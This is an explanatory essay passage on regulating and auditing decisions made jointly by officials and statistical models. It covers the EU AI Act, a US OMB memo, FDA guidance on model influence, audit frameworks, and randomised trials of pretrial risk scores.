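Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, and to interpret its output correctly and disregard that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much, because reviewers in experiments often missed wrong advice.

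Article 86 comes closest to what Rehill and Biddle ask for. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a person makes the final decision. Anyone who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A claimant ranked at the bottom could ask how the caseworker used the score, as well as how the forest produced it. The Act does not say how precise the answer must be, so a reply as vague as "the caseworker took the score into account" might be enough.

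The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the text of Articles 6(3), 14 and 86 unchanged. The official reasons, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A public authority that already has a system in use by 2 December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design sooner. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but that article depends on a system being high-risk under rules that do not yet apply, so it is probably of little use to claimants before December 2027.

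The guidelines are provisional too. The Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but even the final version will not bind the courts.

### "A principal basis" in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 classifies AI used by American federal agencies as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. High-impact systems must meet minimum practices, including human oversight and appeals. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

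The article "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so the rules may still cover the model when an official also considered a budget and a site visit. Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Human oversight is one of the duties, as in the EU AI Act, and does not exempt a system from the others.

If a federal agency ranked claimants with the forest and mostly followed the list, the ranking would be high-impact under the memorandum. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not apply to the same ranking in a state unemployment office or to the models states use to profile new claimants. A state could adopt similar rules itself.

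The memorandum might cover the closure. The 2024 version it replaced protected rights only in decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity", and the new definition drops that phrase. An agency that closed a course mainly because of a causal forest could therefore plausibly be using high-impact AI. But remedies such as an individual appeal make little sense for a nationwide rule, which suggests that the drafters were still thinking of individual cases.

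### Influence as a matter of degree

All these tests have a threshold, which a system either crosses or does not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a sliding scale instead. Its draft guidance of January 2025 deals with AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will accompany it. Then it assesses the model's risk, which has two parts:

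- Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes, relative to the other evidence on the same question.
- Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong.

The higher the risk, the more testing and documentation the FDA expects.

In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants stay in hospital for monitoring and which go home. The model has a lot of influence and a wrong decision could have severe consequences, so the model needs thorough scrutiny. In another, a model checks from photographs whether a factory has filled vials correctly. A wrong dose would be serious, but the factory also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is moderate.

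The same reasoning applies to a training course. Suppose a causal forest built from job-centre records estimates that a course raises the chance of being in work by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. The course is worth its cost if it adds at least 3 points. A ministry with no other evidence would close the course.

Now suppose the ministry also has a randomised trial of the same course, which found an effect of 5 points with a standard error of 1. If officials weight each estimate by its precision, as in the updating formula, the forest's share is:

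(1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

| | Forest alone | Forest and trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of the forest | 1 | 0.2 |
| Combined estimate | 2 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 |
| Decision | Close the course | Keep the course |
| Forest estimate that would reverse the decision | 3 or more | Less than −5 |
| Effect of a 1.5-point error in the forest | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The model and the consequences of a wrong decision are the same in both columns. If unrecorded motivation makes the forest's estimate 1.5 points too low, the ministry without a trial closes a course that was worth keeping. The same error has little effect on the ministry with a trial. It would be reasonable to demand a sensitivity analysis, placebo tests and an outside review from the ministry that has only the model, and much less from the ministry with a trial.

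A model with a low weight can still change the decision. If the trial had found 3.2 points instead of 5, the ministry would have kept the course based on the trial alone. Adding the forest's estimate gives 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.96, so the ministry closes the course. Few people would call the forest a principal basis for that decision, because it has only a fifth of the weight, yet it changed the outcome. An official can check for this by asking what the decision would be without the model's estimate.

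The other evidence must also be independent. A second study of the same job-centre records would appear to reduce the forest's weight in the decision, but both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

One of the FDA's remedies for an inadequate model is to reduce its influence by adding other kinds of evidence. This fits Rehill and Biddle's argument well, because it improves the joint decision without changing the model. The FDA's approach is also the easiest of these to adapt to general policy, since its definitions do not require a decision about an individual. But a labour ministry does not have to follow the guidance, which is not binding even in the FDA's own field.

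The approach also assumes that people know a model's influence in advance. A drug company has to describe the context of use before the regulator accepts the evidence. But officials often decide how much weight to give a study after seeing its findings, and may not know afterwards how much they gave it. Practice can also differ greatly from the plan, as when Swiss caseworkers ignored programme recommendations.

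### What covers a national policy?

Side by side, the tests reach the ranking far more often than the closure.

| Test | Closing the course to everyone over 50 | Ranking individual claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Covered if the ranking plays a determining role |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not covered | Covered if no person is meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk from December 2027, even with a reviewer |
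| US memorandum M-25-21 | Arguable, if the estimate was a principal basis | High-impact if a federal agency mostly follows the ranking |
| FDA approach, by analogy | Scrutiny depends on the other evidence and on how many people lose out | High influence, with consequences for each rejected claimant |

The closure could easily affect more people than a year of rankings. The rules don't cover it because most of them grew out of data protection and civil rights, where the typical victim is one person wrongly assessed by a computer. Jobseeker A has no such complaint, and the ministry may never have looked at A's record.

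Data protection law encourages keeping statistical research separate from decisions about individuals. The GDPR gives researchers and statisticians extra freedom to reuse personal data, but its preamble says that statistical results should not support decisions about any particular person. An evaluation unit may therefore have obtained its records on more generous terms because it was not going to rank anyone. If a job centre then uses the forest to choose among claimants, it may lose the legal basis for using the data, as well as taking on new duties under the AI Act.

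General policy falls mostly under older public law, which hardly mentions models. English judges can strike down a decision if the minister did not take reasonable steps to gather the relevant information, a principle from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside. American courts can set aside an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Both tests concern what the decision-makers knew and how they reasoned, which is close to what Rehill and Biddle want to oversee.

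But these courts usually leave the merits of a policy alone, and some policies they cannot review at all. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had decided to end a programme for disabled children in the Southwest and spend the money on a national one. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because Congress had left the agency free to divide up its general budget. If a federal agency paid for A's course out of similar funds, A would probably have no case, however poor the evaluation was.

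Equality law can require closer scrutiny of the evidence. British public bodies must have due regard to how their policies affect people of different ages, races and sexes, among others. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never tried to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the supplier's secrecy about some details as an excuse. If a British ministry closed a course to people over 50 because of a causal forest, it would have to show that it had considered the effect on older people, and might have to show that it had asked whether the estimate for them was reliable. The duty is only to consider these things, so the ministry could still close the course.

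The United States also has a rule that depends on how much an analysis influences policy. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to hold "influential" statistical information to a higher standard. Information is influential if an agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must disclose enough about the data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis, although confidentiality can limit what they release. The causal forest estimates behind a nationwide closure would probably qualify, whether or not an official made the final decision.

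People affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it and appeal within the agency if it refuses. A could use this to challenge the estimate for people over 50, which neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would allow. But the request concerns only the published information, so the agency could correct the estimate and still keep the course closed. American courts have generally refused to enforce the Act for people whose requests fail.

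## How can a decision made by a person and a model together be audited?

If an agency corrects its published estimate and keeps the course closed, an auditor still has to find out how officials used the estimate. This requires following the evidence from the question the ministry first asked to what happened after it decided.

### Following the evidence

The audit below has eight steps. The last column gives the nearest standard check on an automated predictive system, such as the one that sends letters to new benefit claimants.

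| Step | Record needed | Question to ask | Fault it could reveal | Check on a predictive system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The request to the analysts, with the options under discussion | Did the study compare the options officials were choosing between? | The study compared the course with a workshop, but officials were choosing between the course and nothing | Does the system predict the right outcome? |
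| Estimate | Code, variables, assumptions, independent review | Does the study design support a causal reading? | Nobody recorded motivation | Accuracy on fresh cases, error rates by group |
| Summary shown | Every version of the briefing, and a log of who opened it | What did officials see of the results and their limits? | The briefing left out the uncertainty | Usually none, because nobody has to read a summary |
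| Other evidence | A list of studies and advice, with the origin of each | Is it independent of the model? | Two reports used the same data | Are the input data correct and complete? |
| Weight | Officials' beliefs before and after they saw the estimate | Did their beliefs move in proportion to its precision? | Officials treated a rough estimate as exact | Read the weights from the program |
| Value judgement | The aims and trade-offs officials accepted | Did anyone choose who would lose out? | Nobody considered improving the course | Examine the cut-off and the cost given to each kind of error |
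| Decision | Minutes, rejected options, the name of the person responsible | Would officials have decided differently without the estimate? | They decided before the evaluation arrived | Output logs, explanations, appeals |
| Result | A date and a method for checking what happened | Did the effects that officials expected appear? | Nobody collected data after the closure | Monitor accuracy over time |

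An auditor can read a predictive system's weights and values from its program and settings. Officials may choose their weights and values in a meeting, so a later auditor depends on what somebody wrote down.

The value judgement needs its own row because an auditor can't mark it right or wrong, only check whether anyone made it knowingly. If the minutes never mention adapting the course for older people, the ministry overlooked that option rather than rejected it.

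### What existing forms record

Medicine has a well-developed form for this. GRADE, an international working group on medical evidence, publishes evidence-to-decision frameworks for panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel takes one question, such as whether to offer a drug to a group of patients, and works through about a dozen criteria. These include the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how much patients value each outcome, the cost, the effect on inequality, and whether patients and staff would accept the treatment. For each criterion, the panel records a judgement (for instance, that the benefits are "small"), the research behind it and any other considerations. It then makes a strong or conditional recommendation and explains why.

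The form separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence, two things that American local officials tended to confuse. Panels rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as imprecise results. A causal forest built from job-centre records would usually start at low because the records are observational.

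A labour ministry could adapt the form easily. But GRADE doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so two panels can agree on every line and still make different recommendations. A panel can also choose its recommendation first and fill in the form to match.

*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the British Government Analysis Function, covers an earlier part of the process and divides responsibility for government analysis among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

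The analyst writes a specification for the commissioner to sign. Where possible, the commissioner should say how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. A log records each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who approved it. An assurance statement describes the checks and the known limitations.

These records cover the question and the estimate well. They also cover part of the summary, because the guidance calls for proportionate checks on how analysts communicate results. They cover much less of what happens after the summary. The commissioner should understand and apply the limitations of the analysis, but none of the four roles includes checking whether the commissioner did so.

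The guidance on machine learning is also written for predictive models. Under it, analysts should define "the prediction they wish to make", build the model with some of the data and test it on the rest. An assurer who followed this advice literally with a causal forest could approve a badly biased evaluation, because the held-back data contain no true treatment effects to compare with the model's estimates.

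Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is meant for the public. Government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record names who is responsible for the tool and describes what information the tool gives staff, how they use it in their decisions, what training they need and how people can appeal.

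This comes closer to covering the joint decision than most rules on automated systems do. But the record describes how staff generally use a tool, not what officials did with it in a particular meeting. Such a record suits a ranking that job centres use every week, but a department might doubt that a one-off evaluation counts as a "tool", and then the forest behind a national closure would have no record.

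### Writing down beliefs first

None of these forms measures how much an estimate changed anyone's mind. Measuring that requires officials to state their expectations before they see the estimate, as caseworkers in Fribourg did for each client. Before releasing an evaluation, a ministry could ask each official what effect they expect, how sure they are, and how small the effect would have to be for them to close the course. An official who answers "less than one month" and then closes the course after reading a precise estimate of 1.4 months would need to explain the inconsistency.

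The ministry's document system can record who opened which version of the estimates, and when. If a director signed the closure on Monday and first opened the estimates on Thursday, they probably had little influence on the decision, unless somebody had described them to the director earlier. A log is better evidence that someone did not read a file than that they did, since people can open a file without reading it.

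Officials can also game these records. Someone who already wants to close the course can claim to expect a tiny effect, and then seem to have been right. Writing down a belief may make people more reluctant to give it up. A ministry could reduce both problems by collecting the answers privately and showing officials only the range.

### A sound model and a badly informed decision

In a hypothetical case, a ministry assigns places on a training course by lottery and follows 6,000 jobseekers. A place costs as much as one month of unemployment. A causal forest estimates that the course shortens unemployment by 1.6 months for people under 50, with a standard error of 0.2, and by 0.4 months for older people, with a standard error of 0.8. The ministry closes the course to people over 50, about 2,000 of whom would have taken it each year. One of them complains, and an auditor investigates.

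The question and the model are sound. The trial compared the course with no course, which was the choice the ministry faced. The lottery was fair, the auditor can reproduce the estimates, and placebo tests show no effect where there should be none.

The auditor finds the first fault in the briefing. The analysts reported the standard error, but a policy officer left it out when cutting their report to two pages. Officials read that the course saved older people "only 0.4 months, less than it costs". With a standard error of 0.8, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 1.2 months to a gain of about 2.0.

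The minutes mention one other piece of evidence, a note from job-centre managers saying that the course did little for older clients. It seemed to confirm the estimate, but the managers had taken the claim from an early draft of the same evaluation. According to the access log, nobody opened the annex describing an earlier trial of the same course, which found a saving of 1.8 months for people over 50, with a standard error of 0.6.

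Before the briefing, the officials had written that they expected a saving of about 1.5 months. Afterwards, they wrote 0.4. They had adopted the new estimate completely, as if it contained no error. Weighting the two trials by their precision gives a different answer:

weight of the new trial = (1/0.8²) / (1/0.8² + 1/0.6²) = 0.36

combined estimate = 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 1.8 ≈ 1.3 months

This is more than a place costs. The combined standard error is about 0.5, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the true saving is less than a month. A cautious ministry might have kept the course open and collected more data. The ministry closed it instead, which meant that no new data on older people would arrive.

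The minutes contain no value judgement, because the officials thought the figures had settled the matter. The auditor recommends that they decide again with a corrected briefing. They may still close the course because money is short, but they would know that it probably helps the people they are excluding. A more accurate forest would not have prevented the mistake unless it also produced a much more precise estimate, and an auditor who used only the checks for a predictive system would have found nothing wrong.

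### Hiding the model's output at random

When people make the same kind of decision many times, researchers can show them the model's output in a random subset of cases and compare the results with the rest. Researchers have tried this in courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal justice and separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and how it affects judges' decisions. The evidence so far suggests that scores have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

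*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score with real judicial decisions. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. The score tested, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

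Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the arrested person's job and family. Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The results below come from interim data on 1,891 people in the trial's first year.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, with a standard error of 2.0. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the underlying counts in a longer version of the paper, and these show how often the judge required cash bail:

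| The formula recommended | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge became harsher when the formula recommended bail and more lenient when it did not. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only the overall rates would have concluded that the score made no difference.

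It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure how much that number changes when the judge sees the scores. The judge saw them in randomly chosen cases, so the cases with scores and the cases without should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary bail, so if the share who get a signature bond rises, the share who get unnecessary bail must fall by the same amount.

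The counts in Imai and colleagues show how this works for new crimes:

| Share of all cases | Score hidden | Score shown | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, followed by a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, with no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 |

Before rounding, the first and last rows add up to about 1.7 percentage points fewer errors. The standard error of this simple comparison is about 3.7 points, so the score may have helped slightly, made no difference or done some harm. The more refined analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

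The researchers could also estimate how the formula would have performed without a judge, although it never made the decision alone in the trial. Some outcomes are missing, so the estimate is a range, but it was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. The formula recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The data show that the judge did better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. Below that ratio, they don't show which did better.

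Researchers can evaluate any system this way if they can compute its recommendations for the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it, too, was harsher than the judge. Today's much stronger models might do better, and researchers could use the same data to help find out.

This measure of accuracy treats the decision as a forecast. It counts bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. Imai and colleagues also examine the causal effect of bail. They estimate that 67% of people would return to court under any of the decisions, 13% would return only if the judge required enough bail, and 20% would miss court regardless, so bail secures attendance only for the 13%.

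These estimates assume that the data included everything relevant the judge knew. The judge sometimes heard about jobs and family ties that were not in the data, so the researchers also checked how much the results changed when this assumption failed. They found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with men at higher risk of committing violent crime. That would widen an existing gap between the sexes, although the score does not use sex. They found no clear difference by race.

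### When people get used to a model

In Dane County, as in Fribourg, what people learned from the advice they saw could have affected their decisions in cases where it was hidden. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, but they acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect them. Most researchers do not address the problem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

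The paper defines four effects that help separate these changes. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model recommends programmes to caseworkers, and the outcome is the share of their clients who find work.

| Caseworkers' access to the model | Clients who find work |
| --- | --- |
| Never had it | 50% |
| Have it today for the first time | 56% |
| Have had it for a year, including today | 53% |
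| Had it for a year, but not today | 47% |

- The immediate effect is 56 − 50 = +6 points.
- The habituation effect is 53 − 56 = −3 points.
- The global effect, the sum of those two, is 53 − 50 = +3 points.
- The skilling effect is 47 − 50 = −3 points.

In this example the model helps, but half the benefit disappears as caseworkers get used to it, perhaps because they stop questioning its advice. They also do worse without the model than if they had never used it, so a breakdown would harm an office that relies on it. A one-day trial would have shown only the six-point gain.

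Researchers can estimate all four effects with what the paper calls a stepped double wedge design, which randomises decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have access, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. The researchers also record the hidden recommendations. The design removes the bias from changing behaviour, but its estimates are less precise, and the model has to stay the same throughout the trial.

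### Why a single national policy is different

A ministry closes a course nationwide only once, so there is no comparison group of similar closures in which officials didn't see the estimates. Even for frequent decisions, these experiments need many cases. At the precision of the simple comparison above, researchers would need more than 50,000 bail hearings to reliably detect a two-point fall in errors. Course closures are also harder to score than bail decisions. Researchers can check whether a person released on a signature bond commits a new crime, but no outcome shows directly whether closing a course was right.

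Randomised comparisons can sometimes serve as a partial substitute. If hundreds of municipalities face the same choice, researchers can randomise which of them receive the evidence, as they did with Brazilian mayors. A ministry can also close the course first in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest. That comparison would show how the closure affects jobseekers, but not whether the model improved the officials' decision.

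An auditor can also give the original file to new panels of officials and include the model's estimates in only half of the copies. If the panels that see the estimates close the course much more often, the estimates persuade people like the original officials. This makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the estimates influenced the original decision.

### Would the audit cost too much?

A full audit of every decision would cost more than some decisions are worth. The Government Analysis Function scales its checks to the risk and complexity of the analysis. It asks for more assurance when methods are new or effects on the public are large. It asks for less when an analysis is only one part of a broad evidence base, although the evidence base as a whole is still likely to need significant checking.

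The same principle can apply to joint decisions. Ministries already keep briefings and minutes, and recording a few expectations takes little time. An auditor could examine a random sample of decisions, and every decision that a model strongly influenced and in which many people stood to lose. Britain's tax authority has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department in a similar way, including a sample of its most important models.

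Governments already pay for extensive reviews after a serious mistake. When Britain's Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25, it carried out a detailed internal review and commissioned and published an independent one.

Staff time may be the greater obstacle, as it was with the Fribourg questionnaire. Officials will probably fill in a record carelessly if they see no use for it, so a ministry should ask for very few records and show officials what it learns from them.

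### Reasons invented afterwards

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily invented reasons for choices they had not made.

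An official who explains a closure a year later could invent reasons without realizing it. Writing the explanation on the day of the decision helps with memory, but people can invent reasons within minutes. Records made before the decision are harder to reinterpret. If officials wrote in March that only a saving of less than one month would justify closure, they cannot easily claim in June that their threshold had always been two months.

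An auditor can also compare decisions. Suppose a ministry says it closed a course for older people because the estimate was low, but kept a course for young people with an equally low and precise estimate. The low estimate can't be the whole reason. There may be a good explanation, such as a legal duty to train young people, and the auditor can check whether it is true.

Even an invented reason has some use to the people affected, because they can hold the ministry to it. If a ministry says publicly that it closed the course because older people gain less from it than a place costs, the people affected can test that claim. If it turns out to be false, the ministry will find it awkward to keep the course closed.

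### Confidential advice

Officials may write less candidly if they expect outsiders to read their advice, and may hold the real discussion in unrecorded conversations. The Government Analysis Function partly accepts this kind of concern. It says departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but they can leave a model out for reasons that include national security, commercial interests and "policy under development".

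The last of these reasons weakens once the ministry has decided. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information about the formulation of government policy, but after a decision the exemption no longer covers the statistical information that officials used as background. A jobseeker who lost a place could then ask for the estimates the officials saw, though the officials' advice about political risks might stay secret.

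An independent auditor can see more than the public. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to the documents it needs to examine how departments use their resources, but it is not allowed to question the merits of a policy's objectives. It could therefore report that a briefing left out the standard error, without publishing the briefing or saying whether older people deserve the course. The jobseeker would have to trust the auditor about anything that stayed secret.
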